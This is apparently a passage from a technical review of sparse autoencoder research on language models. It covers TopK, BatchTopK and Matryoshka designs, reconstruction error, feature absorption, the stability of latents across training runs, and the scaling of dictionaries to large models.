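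*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* uses TopK, which keeps the *k* largest feature activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. TopK needs no sparsity penalty, so it avoids the shrinkage that the penalty causes, and researchers can set L0 directly instead of tuning the penalty weight λ. At the same sparsity, it gave better reconstructions than the ordinary ReLU design, and its advantage grew with dictionary width. Prediction loss improved more than the improvement in squared error would suggest.

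But TopK uses the same number of latents on every token, however much the token conveys. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) pools the activations from a batch of *n* tokens and keeps the largest *n* × *k*. A token can then use more or fewer than *k* latents, while the average across the batch stays at *k*. After training, a single fixed threshold replaces the pooling, so that a token's latents don't depend on the other tokens in the batch.

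To see how the rules differ, suppose three latents point at right angles to one another and two tokens contain them in the amounts shown in the table. Each rule is set to leave four latents active in total across the two tokens.

| Rule | First token: 1.0, 0.8, 0.3 | Second token: 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with an L1 penalty of 0.4 | 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.4, 0, 0 | 0.21 |
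| TopK, two per token | 1.0, 0.8, 0 | 0.6, 0.2, 0 | 0.10 |
| BatchTopK, two per token on average | 1.0, 0.8, 0.3 | 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.05 |
| JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.25 | 1.0, 0.8, 0.3 | 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.05 |

With BatchTopK, the number of active latents per token ranged from one to more than 80. Very few were active on the marker at the start of each text, which carries little information. BatchTopK gave better reconstructions than TopK on both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, and it degraded the model's predictions less.

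The comparison with JumpReLU again depended on the measure. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK reconstructed the activations with lower squared error at all three sparsity levels that Bussmann and colleagues tested. When the reconstructions replaced the activations, BatchTopK damaged the model's predictions less than JumpReLU at the sparsest level, with 16 active latents on average, but more at 32 and 64.

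### Training on the model's output

If prediction loss is what matters, researchers can train on the model's predictions directly. Braun and colleagues proposed this in 2024, arguing that a dictionary with some reconstruction error may spend its latents on the wrong things. An ordinary autoencoder learns to reproduce whatever varies most, even if no later layer uses it. End-to-end training replaces the squared error with a measure of how much the model's output changes:

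loss = KL(original predictions, predictions with x̂) + sparsity penalty

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. It is the sum, over all possible next tokens, of the original probability times the logarithm of the ratio of the original probability to the new one. If the model originally gave two tokens probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the reconstruction changes them to 60% and 40%, the divergence is about 0.09.

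This method has to run the rest of the language model at every training step, which ordinary dictionary training avoids. The formula also doesn't require x̂ to resemble x, so a dictionary could learn activations that lead to the right predictions through different computations in the later layers. Someone studying its latents would then be studying a computation the model doesn't normally perform.

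*Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) addresses the mismatch by adapting the language model to the dictionary. This can make the reconstruction less harmful, but the latents then describe the adapted model, and a safety team would have to show that its behaviour still matches the original's. This objection would matter much less for a team that could deploy the adapted model itself.

### Fidelity in 2025 and 2026

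Researchers have continued to reduce the error. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin and Townsend, 2026) replaces the fixed ReLU, JumpReLU or TopK rule with a ratio of two polynomials whose shape the autoencoder learns. Upgrading an existing autoencoder adds 20 numbers and takes 4 to 25 minutes of training on a consumer graphics card. The change improved reconstruction at the same sparsity for all three starting rules on three open models. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports better reconstructions than the best existing dictionaries in SAEBench, a standard collection of tests, after training on 500 million tokens.

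These improvements are relative to other dictionaries, so they don't measure how much performance the model still loses. Paulo and colleagues found that replacing the output of one MLP layer in Gemma 2 2B raised the loss by 1.60% with an autoencoder and 0.53% with a skip transcoder. If half of Gemma's loss is reducible and the power is again −0.05, the autoencoder leaves roughly 53% of the effective compute and the skip transcoder roughly 81%. Both are far above 10%, but replacing one MLP layer's output should do less harm than replacing the whole residual stream, because it keeps what the other layers have added.

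The same estimate can be applied to rival methods. Tigges and colleagues accepted a 2.9% rise in loss for keeping only the strongest neuron activations, which under the same assumptions would leave about a third of the effective compute. The estimate is crude, and their result is more impressive because they made the cut throughout the model rather than at one layer. Still, a description based only on strongly active neurons also leaves out something the model uses.

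### What the error contains

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) calculated the reconstruction error, the part of an activation that the dictionary loses, for public dictionaries of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on about 247,000 activations. They then tried to predict this error from the original activation with a linear map, which multiplies the activation by a fixed table of numbers.

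The error was surprisingly predictable. The linear map accounted for between 15% and 72% of its variation, depending on the dictionary, and about half in many cases. A similar prediction of the error's size alone accounted for 70–95% of the variation in size. The reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the originals, but this shrinkage does not fully explain why the error was predictable. If it did, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, whereas the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.5.

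Features missing from the dictionary could explain the predictable part. If the dictionary has no latent for a feature, the feature's direction appears in the error whenever the feature is present. A linear map can then estimate how much of it is missing by measuring the original activation along that direction. Engels and colleagues therefore split the error in two:

error = (part that a linear map can predict from x) + (nonlinear remainder)

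They compared dictionaries of different widths with about 60 active latents. At the middle layers where they had the most dictionaries, the predictable part of the error shrank as the dictionaries got wider, while the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant. One would expect this if wider dictionaries add missing features but can't fix whatever causes the nonlinear part. The nonlinear part did shrink when more latents were active, and at some other layers it also fell somewhat with width.

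If the pattern continues, some of the loss will remain at any dictionary width unless researchers accept less sparsity. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* had already found that its error curves fit better with a constant error term that widening the dictionary doesn't remove. It suggested that activations may contain unstructured noise, or structure that sparse latents can't capture.

Even if the nonlinear part of the error is noise, it apparently affects the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to that part's size. The evidence that the two parts differ in kind is weaker. A new autoencoder trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variation unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the predictable part, and its latents scored about five percentage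 points lower on interpretability.

Engels and colleagues tried a better encoder, keeping the dictionary's directions but replacing the encoder's single pass with a step-by-step search for the best latents on each token. This reduced the total unexplained variance by only 3–5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Reconstructions of earlier parts of the model predicted up to about 10% of the total error, which could help researchers trace a little of what now goes into error nodes.

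They also suggested adding a small dense channel alongside the latents to carry structure that isn't sparse. Like the skip connection in Paulo and colleagues' transcoders, this channel would have no latents to label.

Wider dictionaries also did poorly on mostly the same tokens as narrow ones. Developers can therefore use small dictionaries to predict where large ones will fail, but an auditor who needs to understand a badly reconstructed passage can't count on a larger dictionary to handle it well.

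Wes Gurnee had earlier reported that reconstruction errors harm a model's predictions more than random changes of the same size. Heimersheim and Mendel, and later Lee and Heimersheim, found that the difference disappeared when the random change pointed from one real activation towards another, which is a fairer comparison. A model can tolerate large changes along most random directions because it makes little use of them. Reconstruction errors lie in directions the model does use, so they are harmful, but not unusually so.

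### When a perfect reconstruction explains nothing

A dictionary could have zero reconstruction error and still not be useful. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* gives the extreme example of an infinitely wide dictionary in which exactly one latent is active at a time. It could have a separate latent for every activation the model ever produces. Reconstruction would be perfect, L0 would be 1, and effective compute would be 100%. But each latent would only identify one particular state of the model, and wouldn't show what that state has in common with others.

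Bushnaq mentions the opposite extreme, which is to use the activation's original entries as the latents. These also reconstruct the activation perfectly, without training, but nearly all of them are active at once and few mean anything alone. Good fidelity is therefore informative only if the dictionary is also sparse, limited in width and made of readable latents. This is also why researchers have tried designs such as Matryoshka dictionaries, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones mainly to improve the latents rather than to reduce the error.

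The goals can conflict well before these extremes. In OpenAI's tests on GPT-2, allowing more active latents made the latents harder to explain with simple token patterns but narrowed each latent's effect on the output. It also made the best latents better at detecting known properties, until the number of active latents approached the number of dimensions.

In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment on artificial data whose 128 true features were known. TopK recovered 98.4% of them with 20 active latents per token, but only 23.4% with 50. More active latents normally lower the reconstruction error, so a researcher who judged by the error alone could easily choose the much worse dictionary.

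Tests of dictionary quality other than reconstruction have problems too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin checked how much SAEBench's quality scores vary when a test is repeated on the same dictionary, whether they track the known truth on artificial data, and whether they can distinguish earlier from later stages of training. Two of the scores failed more than one of these checks, and Chanin advises against using them. The others were noisier than researchers had assumed, so a dictionary's small lead on them may be due to noise.

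A more demanding test measures both fidelity and readability. Researchers replace each latent's activation with a value predicted from its explanation, run the decoder, and measure how well the language model works. The remaining performance comes from the part of the model that people can describe. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* tried this on GPT-2 Small with explanations made of short token patterns. The result was better than predicting each token from the one before it, which is a very low standard for a language model. Wider, sparser dictionaries did better than others.

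EleutherAI's *Generating text using NL to simulate activations* reports the same kind of test using explanations in plain English. The researchers could not replace a whole layer this way without dramatically degrading the model. Using the explanations, they identified fewer than half of the active latents and could not predict their values well. They correctly identified 90% of the inactive ones, but they estimate that coherent text would need closer to 99.9% if every latent had to be predicted. In a dictionary of 131,072 latents with about 60 active on each token, a 10% error rate would wrongly switch on about 13,000. Even 99.9% accuracy would leave about 131 false activations per token, more than twice the number of real ones.

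## Whether the units found are the ones the model uses

A dictionary can reconstruct activations well but divide them into different units from the ones the model uses. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, describe a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A language model given that description could predict quite accurately when the latent was active. But when Paulo and Belrose retrained the dictionary on the same data, changing only its random starting values, the closest latent they could pair with it responded to stray characters inside foreign words.

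A latent can have any of three properties without the others. It is readable if a person can say what activates it. It recurs if similar latents appear in other dictionaries for the same model. The model uses it if later computation depends on what the latent represents. Lamsiyah and colleagues draw much the same distinction, and add that a latent can be useful for a practical task without having all three.

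### Readable latents from random parts

Readability is the easiest property to measure, but it is weak evidence that the model uses the units found. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries for trained transformers with dictionaries for transformers whose weights were random. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, the average scores were similar in several settings. Even a random network gives the word "Paris" a different activation from the word "seven", so a dictionary can find latents for particular words in a network that has learned nothing.

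The other control randomizes the dictionary and leaves the language model unchanged. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B while holding parts of them at or near their random starting values.

| Control | What is random | What a similar score rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained transformer | The language model's weights | Taking the score as proof that the model learned the features |
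| Frozen decoder | The direction each latent adds | Taking the score as proof that the dictionary found the model's directions |
| Frozen encoder | The direction each latent reads along | Taking the score as proof that the dictionary learned when each feature is present |
| Soft-frozen decoder | The starting directions, which training can change only slightly | Taking the score as proof that the directions moved far from where they began |

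The partly random dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at detecting known properties with a few latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 at making targeted edits to the model. The gap was largest in reconstruction, where they scored 0.79 against 0.85.

The soft-frozen control restricts its directions less than its name suggests. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value, so it could still turn by about 37 degrees. A latent that started at right angles to a real feature could therefore end up with a similarity of 0.6 to it, which is a fair approximation. The results show that researchers can't use these scores to tell random directions from learned ones, but the random directions may still be worse.

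Korznikov and colleagues also tested dictionaries on artificial data whose true features were known. They generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each dictionary the correct width and sparsity. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200, although it explained about 67% of the variance, and JumpReLU did about as badly. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs 7–9%. Almost all of the recovered features were among the most common.

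### Splitting and absorption

Researchers noticed early on that latents change with the width of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. In a wider dictionary it split into three latents, for letters, digits and encoded text. This feature splitting is often harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one latent for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lowercase l, and anyone who wants all the words starting with L can use both.

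Absorption causes more trouble. A general latent remains but stops responding to some of the cases it should cover, because a more specific latent responds to them instead. Chanin and colleagues show that the sparsity penalty rewards this whenever one feature occurs only with another, as "the word is *short*" occurs only with "the word starts with S".

Suppose the two features have perpendicular directions s and t, each of length one. The activation for "short" is s + t, which has length 1.41, and the activation for another word starting with S, such as "sand", is just s. The table gives the standard L1 penalty before scaling by λ.

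| Word | One latent per feature | After absorption |
|---|---|---|
| "sand" | "Starts with S" at 1, penalty 1 | "Starts with S" at 1, penalty 1 |
| "short" | Both latents at 1, penalty 2 | "Short" at 1 and "starts with S" at 0, penalty 1.41 |

After absorption, the "short" latent adds s + t by itself, so the reconstruction is still perfect. The "starts with S" latent now has the encoder direction s − t, so its activation is 1 on "sand" and 1 − 1 = 0 on "short". Absorption needs only one active latent for "short", while the correct description of the features needs two, so training favors absorption. Rules that limit the number of active latents, such as TopK, have the same effect.

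To look for this in a real model, Chanin and colleagues had Gemma 2 2B name the first letters of words and examined public dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. In one dictionary, a latent that seemed to represent "starts with S" was active on most such words but not on "short", which the model could still spell. A latent for the word "short" was active instead. Its similarity to the "starts with S" direction was about a fifth of the main latent's, but it was about five times as active, so it added roughly as much of that direction.

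Ablating the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction before ablating it, the ablation had little effect. So the model was using the first-letter feature, even though the latent that appeared to represent it was inactive.

An inactive latent is therefore poor evidence to an auditor that a feature is absent. A latent for deception could have similar gaps, and the examples that activate it most strongly would not reveal them. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. They think their measure probably underestimates the problem, because it counts only cases where the main latent is completely off and one other latent clearly dominates.

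### Matryoshka dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the training objective to remove some of this incentive. In a Matryoshka dictionary, named after Russian nesting dolls, the smallest dictionary might consist of the first 1,000 latents, the next of the first 4,000, and so on. Each has to reconstruct the activation without help from the latents outside it:

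loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²

Here x̂₁ is the reconstruction from the smallest dictionary, and x̂ₙ is the one from the full set. A rule such as BatchTopK keeps the latents sparse.

In the example above, suppose the smallest dictionary has the "starts with S" latent but not the "short" latent. On "short", its squared error is 1 if the "starts with S" latent is active, because it misses only t, and 2 if that latent is off, because it misses both directions. Absorption now adds error in the small dictionary, and this can outweigh the gain in sparsity. General features also tend to end up in the early latents, because a small dictionary reduces its error most by covering common features.

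On artificial data with known parent and child features, an ordinary dictionary turned the parent latent off whenever a child was active, while the Matryoshka version correctly kept it on. Bussmann and colleagues then looked at a small model trained on children's stories. In an ordinary dictionary with 300 latents, one latent responded to female words and names, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a dictionary with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own latent.

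On Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka dictionaries had much less absorption than ordinary dictionaries and did better at detecting known concepts and removing chosen concepts. Their performance usually held steady or improved as they got wider, whereas other designs often got worse. Matryoshka dictionaries reconstructed activations slightly less accurately, but that seems a worthwhile tradeoff, since we can learn little about the latents from reconstruction alone.

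But nesting fixes only part of the problem. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that it doesn't guarantee the same useful latents in every training run or at every sparsity level. In the artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues, Matryoshka dictionaries were among those that recovered only 7–9% of the features. They found a few more of the moderately common features than other designs did, but missed some of the most common ones.

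### Canonical units

Some researchers had hoped that a wide enough dictionary would list a model's true features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) say that such canonical units would have to be unique, complete (leaving nothing out) and atomic (impossible to break into smaller meaningful parts).

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether dictionaries are complete by moving latents from wider ones into narrower ones, a procedure it calls stitching. Its dictionaries for GPT-2 Small range from 768 to 98,304 latents. A latent that improves the narrower dictionary's reconstruction must carry information that dictionary lacked, while one that worsens it probably duplicates latents already there. Latents tended to help if their cosine similarity to every latent in the narrower dictionary was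 below 0.7. By that standard, 657 of the latents in a dictionary of 1,536 were new compared with one of 768, including a latent that responded to the phrase "make sure".

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether a sparse autoencoder's latents can be broken into smaller units by training a second sparse autoencoder on their directions. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 units and used about four of them to rebuild each of the 49,152 directions. A latent for Albert Einstein broke into units for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

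This is partly because, as in the triangle example, training for sparsity favours giving a combination its own latent. A narrow dictionary might have three latents for colours and three for shapes, with two active for each coloured shape. A wider one can have nine latents, one for each combination, such as blue squares, so that only one is active at a time. The wider dictionary is sparser, but it matches how the model works less closely if the model handles colour and shape separately.

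I find the stitching result more convincing than the Einstein one. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, and the rest could include something specific to Einstein. A model might also place Einstein's direction near those for science and German because those associations are useful, yet still use it as a single unit. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they did not test dictionaries as wide as the largest ones for Claude 3 Sonnet. They recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task.

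### Different random seeds

Uniqueness is the easiest requirement to test, because researchers can train the same dictionary twice. Paulo and Belrose did this for an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using 32,768 latents and the same data in the same order, and changing only the random seed, which determines the starting values. They paired latents between the two runs to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

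Two sparse autoencoder training runs shared only 42% of their latents. Across nine runs, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. For Llama 3 8B, two runs with 131,072 latents each shared 30%.

The unshared latents were less readable on average, but many had good descriptions, so any one dictionary probably misses readable latents that another run would have found. Longer training increased the overlap, while widening the dictionary or allowing more active latents reduced it. Dictionaries with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK ones, and earlier studies of narrower L1 dictionaries for GPT-2 had found over 90% agreement. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a practical way to divide up activations rather than a list of the features a model uses.

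### The case for atomic features

In October 2026, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg gave the strongest reply so far in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They accept that dictionaries differ, but argue that this is to be expected if a true list of features exists and every dictionary is too small to hold it.

Their theory assumes that each activation is a sum of a few features from one enormous list. They prove that if the features appear in enough different combinations, a shorter list that still describes every activation exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features at once. In their example, someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until a tree appears alone and has to be described as something like "sidewalktree, no sidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" work better once either appears without the other.

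What they call the recovery principle concerns dictionaries with fewer latents than there are features. Number the features from most to least common, and let pᵢ be how often feature *i* is active. A dictionary with *m* latents that reconstructs nearly as well as possible, at the right sparsity, is guaranteed to recover feature *i* if

pᵢ ≥ C × (pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + … + p_M)

Here *M* is the total number of features and C is a constant that does not depend on *m* or *M*. The sum is the combined frequency of the features that don't fit in the dictionary. Widening the dictionary shrinks this sum, so it should keep the common features and add rarer ones. If frequency falls with the square of a feature's rank, the number of features guaranteed to be recovered grows only with the square root of the width. In simulations, dictionaries recovered many more features than the guarantee covers.

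Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one list of numbers for tasks such as search. They trained TopK dictionaries on about 90 million texts, repeatedly doubling the width from 512 to 131,072 latents and raising the number active at once from 32 to 128.

The theory predicts that many latents in a narrow dictionary will reappear in all wider ones. In the 4,096-wide dictionaries, 73% of latents for the Gemini model and 69% for Nemotron had a match in all five wider dictionaries. The theory also predicts overlap between dictionaries trained on different texts. These dictionaries shared 26–59% of their latents, while sets of principal components fitted to those texts usually shared none of their components and never more than 15%.

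The most surprising prediction is that general latents lost to splitting should return once the dictionary is wide enough to hold both the general and the specific features. The researchers tested this with words, cities and species. On average, the dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 latents did best at every level, from broad to narrow categories. The table shows how often the best general latent for words starting with "a" in a Gemini dictionary was active on words with four different beginnings.

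| Width | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The gaps that appear at a width of 2,048 have mostly closed at 131,072, where "ah", "ab", "ap" and "as" also have their own latents. However, the dip disappeared when the researchers let the narrower dictionaries use as many latents at once as the widest, so the gaps may have come more from too strict a limit on active latents than from the width. Chanin and colleagues had found that adjusting width and sparsity reduced absorption in Gemma 2 2B without eliminating it.

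Leask and colleagues describe latents in wide dictionaries as compounds of simpler latents from narrow ones, whereas Peng and colleagues describe narrow dictionaries as full of compounds, which they call molecules. One latent in their 4,096-wide dictionary covered mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, each of which had its own latent at a width of 131,072. The directions for two-letter beginnings such as "ab" and "ap" also had a typical similarity of 0.144 at a width of 32,768 but only 0.008 at 131,072, as if they no longer contained a shared "a" component. But because Peng and colleagues used the widest dictionary's latents as stand-ins for the true features, their analysis can't show that those latents are indivisible.

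### How to count a match

Part of this disagreement may come from how each group counts matches. Paulo and Belrose required latents to match in both the direction they read along and the direction they write along. Peng and colleagues' main measure compared only the write directions, with the same threshold of 0.7. This looser rule gave 54.5% agreement between two seeds at a width of 32,768, compared with Paulo and Belrose's 42%. The models and training data also differed, so the rule may not account for the whole gap. Applying the stricter rule to the newer dictionaries would show how much it matters.

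A similarity of 0.7 is also a loose standard for calling two latents the same, because it allows an angle of about 45 degrees between them. A latent from a narrow dictionary could match one latent in a wider dictionary and another in a still wider one, even if those two were at right angles to each other. Peng and colleagues compared each pair of dictionaries separately, so their figure for persisting latents doesn't rule this out. But they got fairly similar results when they compared latents by when they were active instead of by direction, with 60% and 66% of the 4,096 latents persisting.

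I think the choice between percentages and totals explains more of the disagreement. These are the results for the Gemini model:

| Width | Latents matched with another seed | Latents matched in every wider dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 (92%) | 303 (59%) |
| 4,096 | 3,564 (87%) | 2,974 (73%) |
| 32,768 | 17,856 (54%) | 15,881 (48%) |

The share of latents that agree between seeds falls as dictionaries get wider, as Paulo and Belrose found, but the number that agree rises from 470 to nearly 18,000. Wider dictionaries therefore yield more stable features, even though the falling share counts against a complete and unique list. Both research groups also find that common latents are generally more likely to recur. This fits Korznikov and colleagues' results on artificial data, where most designs recovered little besides the most common features.

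*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) partly reconciles the two sides. Across many seeds, models and designs, the latents that recurred carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. The others had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface details, such as particular strings of characters. This is more reassuring for someone studying typical behaviour than for an auditor looking for something rare.

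They also found that unstable latents are not just noise. In artificial data, dictionaries from different training runs could recover the same small group of dimensions that a feature occupied but divide it into different latents.

It is still unclear whether the theory holds inside a language model. Peng and colleagues suggest testing it on the residual stream next. An embedding describes a whole text, while the residual stream also carries grammar, spelling and whatever the model needs to produce the next token. An embedding is also the model's final output, so no later layer computes with it. Even if dictionaries for embeddings agreed perfectly, that would not show whether a language model uses the features they found.

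### Features that form circles

The weekdays show how a latent could be readable and recur in every dictionary without being the unit that the model computes with. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used sparse autoencoders to search for features that need more than one dimension. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B they found that the days of the week lie around a circle, as do the months. If Monday is day 0, the position of day *n* is roughly

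(cos(360° × n/7), sin(360° × n/7))

Each day of the week is about 51 degrees further around the circle than the day before. A model can find the day two days after Saturday by rotating Saturday's position about 103 degrees, to Monday. Engels and colleagues report that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles for this kind of addition.

A dictionary could have seven latents, one for each day of the week, that reconstruct the circle perfectly and have obvious labels. But the list of labels wouldn't show why Saturday plus two gives Monday, because the order of the days lies in the angles between the latents. The thesis *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, 2025) concludes that the circles refute the hypothesis that every feature is a single direction. Dictionaries are still useful, since clusters of their latents revealed the circles.

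Peng and colleagues answer that ordinary features can produce curved shapes if they tend to be active together. They recover such shapes for dates and colours from small sets of latents, so a curve alone is weak evidence against atomic features. The evidence that models use a circle to do arithmetic is harder to explain this way.

Researchers are also still debating how weekday activations are arranged. In ordinary text, many of them seem to fall between two days on the circle. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) considers whether these are real positions between days or the result of a shift that the surrounding text applies equally to every day. To separate the two, it takes passages that end in a weekday and substitutes each of the seven days in turn, keeping the context the same. If the days form seven separate spokes, as the title suggests, that would be easier to reconcile with one latent per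 day.

### Locating what the model computes with

To find out whether a model uses a latent, researchers have to measure the latent's effect on the model itself. Some instead measure its effect on a classifier they trained, which is a weaker test. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) added irrelevant sentences or formatting to prompts and recorded which latents changed. In all 27 dictionaries they studied, these additions caused larger consistent changes than small edits to punctuation or wording. The latents that changed consistently had a large effect on separate safety classifiers that Mei and Ma trained on the latents. But the language model never runs those classifiers, so the result doesn't show that the model uses the latents in the same way.

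*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) tests the model's own behaviour. The benchmark covers four tasks and five models, and one half of it concerns causal variables, the intermediate quantities that a model might compute on the way to an answer. On a multiple-choice question, one such variable could be the position of the correct option. A method has to identify where in the activations the variable is stored. The researchers then change the variable there and check whether the model's answer changes as it should.

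The best method was distributed alignment search, which uses examples of the desired effect to learn which directions to edit. Its advantage over dictionaries is not very surprising, since it is trained to find a specified variable. The stronger evidence against dictionaries is that their latents did no better than the raw entries of the activation vector, which need no training. If dictionaries had separated the model's own variables into individual latents, those latents should have done clearly better.

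Later in 2025, other researchers entered their own methods in a competition based on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods that used nonlinear functions or small neural networks in training improved substantially at locating variables. One explanation is that models store some variables in curved or otherwise complicated forms, which no single direction can capture. The other is that a flexible enough method, trained on examples of an intended effect, can learn to produce it through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

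## Whether the method survives scaling to billions of parameters

Many of the experiments described so far used GPT-2 or Pythia, because small models need little compute and researchers can repeat experiments on them many times. Commercial models are far larger and represent far more concepts. To apply the method to them, researchers have to train very wide dictionaries, keep the latents readable, and cover enough of those concepts at a price someone will pay. They have mostly solved the training problem, but the evidence on readability is mixed, and coverage of rare concepts is poor.

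### Training millions of latents

After the first results on a one-layer model in 2023, a major worry was that the method might never be practical for commercial models. Templeton and colleagues responded eight months later by training three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. They chose the residual stream partly because it has fewer entries than an MLP layer has neurons, so training takes less compute, and partly because they expected to find abstract features at that point in the model.

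| Width | Dead latents | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |

Each dictionary explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, with fewer than 300 latents active on an average token. But increasing the number of latents about eightfold, from 4 million to 34 million, gave only about four times as many live ones, so much of the extra computation went into dead latents.

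A latent can die because training adjusts it only when it is active. If an early update pushes its reading below zero for every activation, it gets no further corrections and stays off. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports up to 90% dead latents when the researchers did nothing to prevent this. In their largest dictionary, which had 16 million latents for GPT-4, only 7% were dead. They credit two changes:

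- At the start of training, each latent reads along the same direction it writes along, so it is useful as soon as it becomes active.
- An extra term in the loss makes the dead latents that are closest to activating try to reconstruct whatever the live ones missed:

extra loss = ‖(x − x̂) − ê‖²

Here x − x̂ is the reconstruction error and ê is the dead latents' reconstruction of that error. With this term, training corrects the dead latents again, and some of them become useful. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of dictionaries for models with up to 35 billion weights, uses the same term and reports a negligible number of dead latents in almost all its dictionaries. Dead latents are therefore no longer a serious obstacle to making dictionaries wider.

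### What the scaling laws predict

Before their largest run, Templeton and colleagues trained many smaller dictionaries to find out how best to divide a given amount of computation between dictionary width and training steps. The training loss fell roughly as a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in computation reduced it by about the same proportion. As computation increased, the best width grew somewhat faster than the best number of training steps.

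OpenAI's researchers fitted a formula to their GPT-4 dictionaries that covers both the width and the number of active latents. With 32 latents active on each token, it comes to roughly

share of variance unexplained = 0.20 + 1.49 × n^(−0.163)

Here n is the width, or the number of latents in the dictionary. A dictionary with 1 million latents leaves about 36% of the variance unexplained, and one with 16 million leaves about 30%. The 0.20 is the error that remains at any width. Halving the error above that constant takes about 71 times as many latents. With 128 active latents, the constant falls to about 0.18, and halving the error above it takes about 23 times as many latents.

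Wider dictionaries also need more text. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for the error to stop improving grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the dictionary's width. A dictionary ten times as wide needs about 4.5 times as much text. Each token also takes ten times as much computation to process, so the total computation grows about 45 times. The 16-million-latent dictionary took 40 billion tokens. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* warns that this trend has to break eventually, because each latent would otherwise have fewer and fewer tokens to learn from.

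The same researchers trained dictionaries on a series of smaller models that shared GPT-4's design. With 32 active latents, larger models needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error, and error fell more slowly as width increased. This is the most direct evidence that the task gets harder as language models grow. The GPT-4 dictionary trained successfully, but when its reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 performed only as well as a model trained with about 10% of the compute.

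The text in those experiments came in snippets of only 64 tokens, so a feature that depends on text thousands of tokens earlier would never have appeared in the training data, however wide the dictionary was. Current models work on tasks that last for hours, so this omission matters more now than it did in 2024.

### Which concepts get a latent

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues searched their largest dictionary and found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. To test for a concept, they gave the model a prompt that ended with the concept's name, took the five most active latents on the last token, and had Claude describe each one. A person then judged whether any description specifically picked out the concept.

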